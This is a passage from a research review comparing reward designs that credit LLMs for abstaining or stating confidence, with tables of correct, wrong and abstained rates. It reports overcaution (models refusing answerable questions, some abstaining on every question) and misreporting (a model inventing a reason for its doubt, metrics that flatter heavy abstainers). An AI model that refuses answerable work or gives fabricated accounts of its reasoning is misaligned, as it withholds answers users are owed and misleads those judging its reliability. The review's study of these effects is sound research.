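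### From thresholds to the Brier score

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive RLCR from the ternary reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a reward that has an answer threshold t, rescaled so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. An answer with probability q of being right earns 2q − 1 on average, so answering still beats abstaining exactly when q > t.

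The model then outputs a confidence c. If c is at least the threshold t, the grader scores the answer; otherwise, the grader counts the response as an abstention. To avoid choosing a single threshold, Wu and colleagues average the reward uniformly over t from 0 to 1.

For thresholds up to c, the answer stands, which contributes c if it is right and −c if it is wrong. For thresholds above c, the response counts as an abstention, and the average picks up the integral of 2t − 1 from c to 1, which is c − c². The totals are

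- for a right answer, c + (c − c²) = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²
- for a wrong answer, −c + (c − c²) = −c².

These rewards are identical to RLCR's. At a stated confidence of 70%, a right answer scores 0.7 + 0.21 = 0.91 and a wrong answer scores −0.7 + 0.21 = −0.49.

The derivation also shows why the penalty for exaggeration is the square of the gap between the model's claimed confidence, c, and its actual chance of being right, q. If a model has a 10% chance of being right but claims 90%, its answer stands at every threshold t between 10% and 90%, where abstaining would have been better. It loses 2(t − q) points on average at each of these thresholds, and the losses add up to (c − q)², or 0.64.

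Whether averaging the rewards produces the Brier score depends on how they are scaled first. Tan and colleagues average the original version, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and get a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 99% confidence then loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR, and the penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches certainty. The reward still doesn't encourage deliberate errors, because right and wrong answers both score 0 at zero confidence. An unlimited penalty does harm only when it applies to right answers given with low confidence.

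Wu and colleagues also try giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and near 1, which produces a form of log score. They cut off the most extreme thresholds, which keeps the penalties finite and avoids the problem with the ordinary log score. Tan and colleagues prove that every confidence reward that passes their test is a weighted average of threshold rewards, plus constants that favour right answers at least as much as wrong ones.

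Experiments with abstention credit and with Brier-style rewards are not independent tests of the guessing explanation, because both rewards discourage unjustified certainty. Abstention credit does this at one confidence threshold, while Brier-style rewards do it at all of them.

Abstention credit has no effect on a model that never abstains, whereas RLCR can still train that model because every response includes a confidence. Even if all eight responses in a group give wrong dates, they provide a training signal as long as their stated confidences differ. A wrong date at 60% confidence loses 0.36 points and one at 90% loses 0.81, so the update favours the less confident response.

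### What the formulas assume about the model

All these derivations assume the model knows q. Once the model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so, as Damani and colleagues point out, q can only describe the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computing power. How useful the reward is depends on how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

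Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on half of a set of questions and a 10% chance on the rest. If it can tell the halves apart, a ternary reward with λ = 1 leads it to answer the first half and abstain on the second, for an average of 0.30 points per question. If it cannot, it estimates a 45% chance of being right on every question, so its best policy is to abstain on all of them and score zero. Under RLCR, a model that can tell the halves apart would average 0.325 points, and one that cannot would average about 0.20 by stating 45% confidence every time. Both would be perfectly calibrated, but only the first model's confidence would help a user decide which answers to trust.

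The formulas also describe the best policy, which training may not reach. In some experiments, training with an error penalty made models refuse even questions they could answer.

Finally, the formulas have no term for whether the reasoning trace is true. Under RLCR, a correct birthday given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points even if the trace cites a made-up obituary as evidence.

Wu and colleagues extend their method to individual claims, but only to the steps of the written solution. They don't grade the private reasoning before it, because confidence in a reasoning step is ambiguous. A step that is right about an earlier mistake may be certain to be true, yet make the whole solution less likely to succeed. They have no true-or-false labels for the solution steps either, so the training signal still comes from whether the final answer is right.

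## Does credit for abstaining cut fabrication, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of grading most directly. They trained copies of the same models on the same questions, some with a binary reward and some with a ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1. The copies trained with the ternary reward gave far fewer wrong answers and somewhat fewer correct ones.

The experiments used two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training used GRPO and questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web documents. The tests covered CRAG and three sets the models had not trained on: NaturalQuestions, which consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The models received documents with each question in the runs with retrieval and relied on what they had learned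 in the others. A larger language model graded the answers. The table gives averages over the four test sets, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, no retrieval:** before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| **Llama, with retrieval:** before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
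| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| **Qwen, no retrieval:** before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| **Qwen, with retrieval:** before training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Binary reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Ternary reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The first version of the paper reported a 28.9% reduction in hallucination. That was a drop of 28.9 percentage points, from 47.7% to 18.8%, for Llama with retrieval. In relative terms, the model gave about 61% fewer wrong answers.

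The rows for the binary reward give the most direct evidence about the cause of fabrication. Without retrieval, training with this reward removed almost all of Llama's abstentions, while wrong answers rose by 10 points and correct ones by 5. Qwen changed in nearly the same way. These results are what we would expect if fabrication is guessing, and the drop in abstentions is large enough to account for the whole increase in wrong answers. The results with retrieval are less clear. Qwen's wrong answers rose by 4 points but Llama's fell by 6, perhaps because training also improved Llama's use of the retrieved documents.

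Gao and colleagues found a similar split when they trained the same two models on NaturalQuestions with a binary reward. Qwen abstained on 32.5% of the test questions before training and never afterwards, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama had abstained on only 6% before training, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% as it learned to answer more questions correctly. Binary training can increase wrong answers by turning abstentions into guesses, but a model that rarely abstains to begin with has few abstentions to lose.

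### What happened to the correct answers?

For every 100 questions, Llama trained with the binary reward and no retrieval answers all of them and gets about 37 right. Trained with the ternary reward, it abstains on about 48 and gets 31 right. It therefore gives about 6 fewer correct answers and about 43 fewer wrong ones. If its other answers did not change, about one in eight of the guesses it replaced with abstentions had been right.

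If fabrication is guessing, a model that stops guessing should also lose some correct answers. Some guesses are right by luck, and a grader can't distinguish those from answers the model has learned. On this view, the binary copy's accuracy of 36.7% overstated how much it had learned.

The one-in-eight figure is a net result from two separate training runs, so individual answers may have changed in both directions. The same calculation gives about one in seven for Qwen without retrieval, and a little over one in five for both models with retrieval. All of these rates are well below the 50% threshold that this reward sets. The low success rate fits the guessing explanation but does not prove it, since a ternary reward discourages answers that are probably wrong, whatever the cause of the error.

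### Does the model abstain on the right questions?

Wei and colleagues picked out the CRAG questions that almost none of their methods could answer. On these, Llama with the ternary reward and retrieval abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly 15.5% of the time. On the full test set, it abstained only 24% of the time. The copy with the binary reward answered nearly all the hard questions wrongly. Because the researchers chose these questions by their results, abstaining on them could hardly reduce the number of correct answers. The contrast with the full set is still informative, because the hard questions were not labeled for the model.

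Llama had some of this ability before training. When the researchers took the majority verdict across several responses from the untrained model, sampling more responses led to fewer wrong answers, more correct ones and more abstentions. Supervised training on reference answers and reinforcement learning with a binary reward both removed nearly all the abstentions.

The supervised results also show that a model can learn to answer everything without any reward for guessing. After ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, Llama without retrieval answered 75.2% of questions wrong and 24.8% correctly, worse on both counts than before fine-tuning. It had learned to imitate confident answers, even to questions whose facts it did not know.

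R-Tuning instead fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer. Wei and colleagues gave a question this label if none of 256 sampled responses was right. Without retrieval, this reduced Qwen's wrong answers to 11.3% but left only 9.8% correct, while the ternary reward produced 12.9% wrong and 18.6% correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training task, a model trained with R-Tuning abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained 2.7% of the time and got 84.6% right, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% before training to 12.7%.

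Wrong answers can also fall because the model gets more questions right. On CRAG questions that name the candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger, the ternary model's wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Abstentions rose by only 4 points, so most of the improvement came from correct answers. Wei and colleagues do not give a binary result for this subset, so the gain could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than the ternary reward. They also added rewards for reasoning quality, which barely changed the share of wrong answers.

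The effect was smaller in Llama-3.3-70B, a stronger model. The ternary reward reduced its wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% on average over the four test sets, and its correct answers stayed at about 51%. OpenAI's o3 got 67% right and 33% wrong on the same tests, so it abstained on less than 1% of questions.

These results depend on a grader that can recognise a correct answer. When the researchers replaced the language model that graded training responses with a simple string-matching rule, the trained model learned to abstain on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. Such a rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording, which makes answering seem riskier than it is. The model answered only 3.6% of questions wrongly, the lowest rate of any model compared, so it would look best if only wrong answers were reported.

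### Raising the price of a guess

If the reward controls how much a model guesses, gradually changing the reward should gradually change the guessing. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this on Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and added the option "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, which they varied. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

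| Abstention reward r | Answer threshold | Granite: correct | wrong | abstained | Qwen: correct | wrong | abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

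Both models abstained more and gave fewer wrong answers at every step. At the lowest setting, r = −0.5, neither model abstained, which fits the theory. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at that setting it scores exactly as much as abstaining, and any hint of the answer makes answering better.

Some models reacted to the threshold much more sharply than others. Granite, which gets about half of these questions right when it answers them all, abstained on most questions once the threshold reached 50% and on every question at 65%. Qwen still answered well over half the questions at 65% and got about 82% of those right.

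The test set had only about 100 questions, so each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points. Differences between neighbouring rows may be noise, but the drop in Qwen's wrong answers from 39% to 10% is much too large to be noise.

In some variants, the size of the reward for abstaining had no visible effect on how often the model abstained. When Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite with R-Tuning before reinforcement learning, it abstained on 4% to 8% of MedMCQA questions at every reward setting they tried. On open-ended mathematics problems, the untrained Granite abstained on only 0.03%, and the rate was zero after reinforcement learning at r = −0.25. GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model almost never samples. Wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34% because the model solved more problems.

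Jha and colleagues taught Granite to abstain before reinforcement learning by using "I don't know" as the label for a random 30% of medical questions. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. They present this as a good trade-off compared with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, correct answers fell by 31 points and wrong answers by only 8, although the two runs used different values of r.

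Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a wider sweep on a larger test. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, keeps the reward for abstaining at 0 and varies the error penalty, λ, up to 20. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty has its full effect on the update. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 hard competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. The last column is the drop in correct answers from the row above divided by the drop in all answers.

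| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 90% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 83% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 88% |

The last column tests how closely abstention follows the rule. When the threshold rises from 83% to 91%, a model that follows the rule exactly should give up only answers with a chance of being right between those figures. The answers that disappeared were right about 88% of the time. The steps to λ = 1 and λ = 5 also fit. The step to λ = 2 does not, but it involves only 2% of the answers. Each row is a separately trained model, so the agreement may be partly luck.

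The first point of penalty removed nearly half the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. Some of the errors it removed were badly formatted answers. The last increase in the penalty lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 2.5. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

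The same researchers trained a smaller model on logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, it solved 84% and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. The penalised models that had not collapsed abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, while the model trained with λ = 20 abstained on everything. Errors in puzzles and mathematics are mostly failed calculations rather than invented facts, so these experiments are better evidence that the reward controls willingness to answer than of where factual fabrication comes from.

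Many of the abstentions followed a failed attempt at a puzzle the model could solve. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the λ = 1 model the same puzzle again after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in all, it solved 92.5%. It still abstained on 0.5%, and its wrong answers rose to about 7%.

Stating the penalty in the prompt, as in the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed, affected abstention much less than training with it. Eleven released models never abstained on 1,273 medical questions, even when the prompt stated penalties of up to 100 points. A model trained with varying penalties in its prompts changed its abstention rate by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for models trained separately at each penalty. At least with this training method, models learned a single level of caution much more easily than they learned to adjust it on request.

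### Can training recover the lost answers?

The share of correct answers among those a model gives up under a ternary reward varies between experiments. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with this reward on CRAG. It abstained on 25% of NaturalQuestions without retrieval, and about 14% of the answers it gave up, compared with the binary copy, had been right. Gao and colleagues trained the same model with the same reward on NaturalQuestions itself. It abstained on 54%, and about 40% of the answers it gave up had been right. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, 58% of the answers their model gave up had been right, so it would have earned more reward by answering those questions.

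Gao and colleagues designed KARL to reduce this excess caution. For each question, the algorithm checks whether any response in the sampled group is correct. If one is, abstentions and wrong answers both receive −1; if none is, abstentions receive +1. The first stage of training uses an ordinary binary reward for some questions, so that the model learns to find answers before it learns to abstain.

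On NaturalQuestions, KARL answered 13 percentage points more of the questions than the ternary copy did, with correct answers up 7.8 points and wrong answers up 5.2. On BioASQ, a biomedical set KARL had not trained on, correct answers were up 18.7 points and wrong answers 5.5. KARL therefore fabricates more than the ternary copy on both sets, but most of its additional answers are correct. The claim that KARL maintains accuracy is relative to the untrained model, which got 38.7% of NaturalQuestions right. KARL got 42.7% right, and the binary copy got 56.3%.

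KARL gets more answers partly by setting a lower threshold for answering. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If it does, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer and grades abstaining no better than a wrong answer, as binary grading does. The ordinary ternary reward would favour abstaining on such a question.

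*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps the ternary reward and adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. In the earlier example with one right date, two wrong dates and one "I don't know", p is one third, so the abstention's advantage rises from +0.30 to +0.63. If every attempt had been right, the added term would have lowered the abstention's advantage by 1.

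The adjustment always pushes in the same direction as the ternary reward, because an abstention scores above the group's average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The gain was correspondingly small. On AbstentionBench, which includes many questions that a model should decline, TIAR scored higher than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 subsets. The score combines how well a model declines unanswerable questions with how well it avoids declining answerable ones. If each subset were a coin toss, TIAR would win at least 17 about a third of the time. Average accuracy was 72.6% with the adjustment and 72.7% without it. Pan and colleagues ran the training only once.

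### How can a binary reward teach a model to abstain?

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, greatly reduced fabrication with a binary reward. A program retrieves web documents related to the question, and a language model checks the response against them. The response earns 0 if anything in it contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer, whereas ordinary binary grading scores it as an error.

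Abstaining always earns full reward, so the reward alone never favours answering. The model keeps answering because the training objective also penalises moving away from the starting model's behaviour. Under this kind of objective, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, while wrong answers become less likely.

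For example, suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, answers wrongly 18% and abstains 2%. If training removed all the wrong answers and kept the ratio of correct answers to abstentions, the model would be correct about 98% of the time and abstain 2%. On a harder question, where it starts with 1% correct answers, 94% wrong answers and 5% abstentions, it would abstain 83% of the time. Real training removes wrong answers less precisely, because a model often can't tell them from its correct ones, but the calculation shows why abstention would grow mainly on hard questions.

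GRPO works in the same direction. If every response to a question is correct, they all earn 1, so the question doesn't push the model towards abstaining. In the group with one right date, one abstention and two wrong dates, the right date and the abstention each get an advantage of +1, and each wrong date gets −1.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way on ordinary user requests. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% and the model abstained on 55.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and the model abstained on 27.5%.

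They also tested the model with a prompt that required its best guess. It got 20.6% of PopQA right, compared with 20.2% before training, and 48.8% of GPQA, compared with 48.2%. The model had kept its knowledge, and the correct answers it lost when it could abstain, including lucky guesses, returned when it had to guess. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two separately trained models that accuracy fell because the model guessed less often.

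The effect extended to longer texts. In biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model stopped making were false.

The method needs careful tuning. When the penalty for departing from the starting model was too weak, responses became short and uninformative, which is the easiest way to avoid contradicting a document. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if performance on any general test fell by more than 10%. The reward reduced fabrication, but they did not train a copy with ordinary binary grading, so we don't know how much fabrication binary grading would have added.

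The table compares the methods whose share of wrong answers is known. Each arrow runs from the comparison model to the model with credit for abstaining. Some figures for the untrained Qwen3 are calculated from its wrong answers and selective accuracy.

| Method and test | Comparison model | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Right among answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama, four sets, no retrieval | Binary reward | 37% → 31% | 63% → 21% | 100% → 52% | 12% |
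| Ternary reward in Gao and colleagues, Llama, NaturalQuestions | Binary reward | 56% → 35% | 44% → 12% | 100% → 46% | 40% |
| KARL, same model and test | Binary reward | 56% → 43% | 44% → 17% | 100% → 59% | 33% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, λ = 1, mathematics | λ = 0 | 88% → 88% | 11% → 6% | 100% → 94% | 14% |
| Same, λ = 10 | λ = 0 | 88% → 63% | 11% → 3% | 100% → 66% | 75% |
| Chen and colleagues, PopQA | Untrained model | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% | 92% → 45% | 5% |
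| Same, GPQA | Untrained model | 49% → 44% | 50% → 28% | 99% → 73% | 18% |

Between almost none and three quarters of the answers that models gave up by abstaining would have been correct. The share was lowest on PopQA, where the model could answer few questions correctly, and highest where a model that was usually right faced a penalty of 10 points.

### Can a language model choose not to answer?

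Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that fabrication is not guessing, because guessing requires an alternative, such as staying silent. In their view, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) always computes a next token, with no mechanism for withholding output and no internal state that corresponds to not knowing. They conclude that it fabricates wherever its training data are thin, and that rewards can change the style of its output but not this behaviour.

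A model that must produce some text can still produce "I don't know". The guessing explanation needs only two possible outputs, an answer and an abstention, and a reward that changes their relative probability. Ackermann and Emanuilov partly anticipate this reply. They accept that a model can learn to write "I don't know", but describe this as one more verbal pattern and argue that the model has no internal basis for using it at the right moment.

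If abstentions were unrelated to whether the model would have been right, they would remove correct and wrong answers in proportion. Llama trained with the binary reward got 36.7% right without retrieval. The copy trained with the ternary reward abstained on 48.5% of the questions. Had the binary model abstained on that share at random, it would have had about 19% correct and 33% wrong. The ternary copy had 31% correct and 20.5% wrong, mostly on test sets it had not trained on. Its selective accuracy was about 60%, compared with 37% under random abstention. On PopQA, selective accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

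This test leaves open a weaker version of the objection, that the model may abstain because a question resembles others where abstaining was rewarded, for instance because it contains a rare name, without any further sense of its own ignorance. These experiments can't rule this out for factual questions. It explains the logic puzzles less naturally, since the same model could abstain on one attempt and solve the identical puzzle on the next. A reward can teach a model to abstain if some cue predicts its errors, whether or not one calls that cue knowledge of ignorance.

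In their experiments, Ackermann and Emanuilov used a separate program, the Licensing Oracle, to check a model's claims against a structured database and block any it could not confirm. It let no false answers through on questions about American rivers and about philosophers. This shows that an external check can stop fabrication where a reliable database exists. The experiments provide little evidence about rewards, because the program filters the model's output without changing how the model is rewarded.

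Their position is more persuasive as a claim about the limits of changing the grading. The ternary model still answered 15.5% of the hardest CRAG questions, where almost any answer would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues likewise trace the original errors to the statistics of pretraining, so both sides agree that changing the grading does not give the model facts it lacks.

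## Does training for calibrated confidence cut fabrication or only label it?

Models that get credit for abstaining learn to say "I don't know" in place of wrong answers. RLCR and similar rewards instead train models to attach a confidence score to each answer, including the wrong ones. In most of the experiments, models trained this way gave about as many wrong answers as models trained with a binary reward, but marked many of their own as doubtful. Users see fewer fabrications only if a further step withholds or replaces the doubtful answers.

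### What RLCR changes

Damani and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, with a binary reward and others with RLCR. The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the 20,000 questions and both from another third, so the models often lacked the evidence they needed. They then tested the models on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six datasets not used in training, which covered trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

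The table shows calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The classifier in the third row is a second language model that the researchers trained to predict whether the binary copy's answers were right.

| | HotpotQA: correct | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: correct | ECE | AUROC |
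|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR got 37.9% of questions wrong and the model trained with the binary reward got 37.0% wrong, a difference well within the margin of error. The binary-reward model's stated confidence was near 100% for almost every answer, so its calibration error equals its error rate. The RLCR model's stated confidence closely matched its accuracy.

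RLCR was slightly more accurate than the binary copy on the unfamiliar sets, but most of that gain came from the two mathematics sets. It did no better on the two sets that test recall of facts, getting 60.8% of TriviaQA right, compared with 62.2% for the binary copy, and 12.1% of SimpleQA, compared with 12.4%. Under either reward, about 88% of the answers to SimpleQA were wrong.

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The binary copy named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR copy wrote in its trace that it would need to look the winner up, then answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence. Under RLCR's formula, that answer loses about 0.06 points, but it would lose a full point at 100% confidence.

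The RLCR copy also wrote an analysis of its doubts, in which it claimed that the society's website gives no information about the winner, though it had not consulted the website. The reward does not penalise this claim, and would reinforce it if it helped the model reach a suitably low confidence score. A single example can't show how common such claims are, but it shows that an answer with an appropriate confidence label can come with a fabricated reason for that label.

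The remaining wrong answers are not evidence against the guessing explanation. RLCR still rewards an honest guess slightly more than admitting ignorance. If models fabricate because guessing is rewarded, they should keep guessing but state lower confidence, which is what the models did.

### Was it the reward or the prompt?

RLCR differs from binary training in two ways. It scores the stated confidence, and its prompt tells the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. Damani and colleagues tested the two trained copies with and without the analysis:

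| | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar sets | Tokens per HotpotQA response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Binary reward, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. On HotpotQA, asking the binary copy to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error by only 0.03, whereas the RLCR copy's error without the analysis was 0.28 lower than the binary copy's. This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the reward from that of the analysis, because the researchers removed the analysis only at test time, after the RLCR copy had practised writing it throughout training.

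Damani and colleagues also trained a model with half credit for abstaining. When they told it never to abstain, it answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, the same as RLCR, but its calibration error was 0.31. Learning when to abstain had done little to calibrate the confidence it stated when it had to answer.

On HotpotQA, the probabilities the binary copy assigned to the words of its answers predicted whether those answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. The binary copy's own stated confidence was at chance. So, at least on familiar questions, binary training left a usable signal about errors inside the model that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

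The results were similar for OLMo-2-7B, a model from a different developer. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 with the binary reward to 0.09 with RLCR. The gains were smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error fell from 0.36 to 0.23 and whose AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

### A warm-up that spoiled the answers

In a second set of experiments, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a mathematics collection. The model trained with RLCR got 72.7% right on three mathematics tests, compared with 72.9% for one trained with the binary reward, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. But its analyses of uncertainty were generic and seldom mentioned particular steps. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore tried fine-tuning the model on 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1.

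The warm-up improved calibration slightly further, to 0.08, but accuracy on five unfamiliar sets fell to 43.8%. RLCR without the warm-up got 50.9%, the binary copy 52.5% and the untrained model 47.8%. The researchers read the model's responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an apparently random number in the answer field. They had first suspected that it had forgotten what it knew. Accuracy rose to 49.8% when they added a line to the prompt telling the model not to answer with random numbers when a question was unrelated to mathematics.

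Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a formatting habit. These errors fit neither explanation of fabrication well, since the model did not need to guess and the trace was often right. Calibration error on the unfamiliar sets was lower with the warm-up (0.18) than without it (0.25), so reporting only calibration would have made the worse model look better.

### Do other confidence rewards cut wrong answers?

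A July 2026 comparison by Tan and colleagues suggests that changing how confidence is scored would not remove the wrong answers that persist under RLCR. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a correctness-only reward and with seven rewards that are each maximised by trying to answer correctly and reporting confidence honestly. One of the seven was RLCR's reward. The others differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence relative to underconfidence.

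On the hardest HotpotQA questions, where both needed paragraphs were missing, the correctness-only model got 21.0% right, and the models trained with the seven confidence rewards got between 19.2% and 21.1%. Accuracy on Big-Math was just as stable. The choice of reward did change the bias of the stated confidence. Across three models and several datasets, rewards that punish overconfidence lightly tended to leave the model more overconfident, and the correctness-only reward left it the most overconfident.

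One reward has a penalty for wrong answers that grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. On the easier problems in a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy under this reward was 33%, compared with 53% under the correctness-only reward and 51% under RLCR's reward. This reward does not favour deliberate errors, so the lower accuracy probably arose during training.

None of these rewards led to substantially fewer wrong answers than training for correctness alone. A developer can use them to choose how cautious the labels are, but the accuracy of the answers stays about the same.

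### Labels for answers that never change

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained only the confidence score that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave after its answer, a whole number from 0 to 10. The share of wrong answers on TriviaQA therefore stayed at about 37% after training.

Training made the model's confidence ratings much more useful. Before training, the model rated most of its answers 8 or higher. On TriviaQA, AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.59 to 0.86. On QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers, training on that set cut calibration error from 0.53 to 0.08, but three quarters of the answers the model listed were still wrong.

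Some of this improvement carried over to other subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, training on TriviaQA cut the model's calibration error from 0.45 to 0.11 and raised its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, calibration error stayed at about 0.29 but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Calibration error can also be low when AUROC is poor. Damani and colleagues adapted this method to their own setting by taking the binary copy and training only its analysis and confidence. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. A model can get this result by stating roughly its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which doesn't help in deciding which answers to withhold.

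### What would withholding achieve?

Damani and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers remain if a system shows only answers above some confidence threshold, but their Brier scores set an upper limit. A wrong answer with at least 90% confidence has a squared error of at least 0.81. RLCR's average squared error on SimpleQA was 0.24, so at most about 30% of the questions (0.24/0.81) can have received such an answer. The binary copy's average was 0.88, which is possible only if nearly all its wrong answers came with almost full confidence.

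A system that withheld every answer with confidence below 90% would therefore show a wrong answer to at most 30% of SimpleQA questions with RLCR, and to nearly 88% with the binary reward. We can't tell from this calculation how many of RLCR's correct answers would also be withheld, though it had few on SimpleQA. The risk of losing correct answers is clearer on CommonsenseQA. RLCR got 91.3% right there, but its calibration error was 0.30, mostly because its confidence was too low, so a strict threshold would hide many correct answers.

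Wu and colleagues measured withholding more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with the same Brier-based reward as RLCR. They tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and on SimpleQA, although they had not trained it on factual questions. Stating the threshold in the prompt had failed earlier, so they had the model state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards.

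Wu and colleagues also tried a method that keeps the reward for answers binary. The training algorithm PPO, an alternative to GRPO, includes a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward a response will earn. With a binary reward, this prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. They used the critic's estimate at the end of the response as the confidence.

Wu and colleagues' main measure is the gain in signal-to-noise ratio. At any threshold, the ratio is the share of questions for which the system shows a right answer, divided by the share for which it shows a wrong one. They average each share over all thresholds from 0 to 1, divide the first average by the second, and divide the result by the ratio when the system shows every answer. The gain is the logarithm of that final number.

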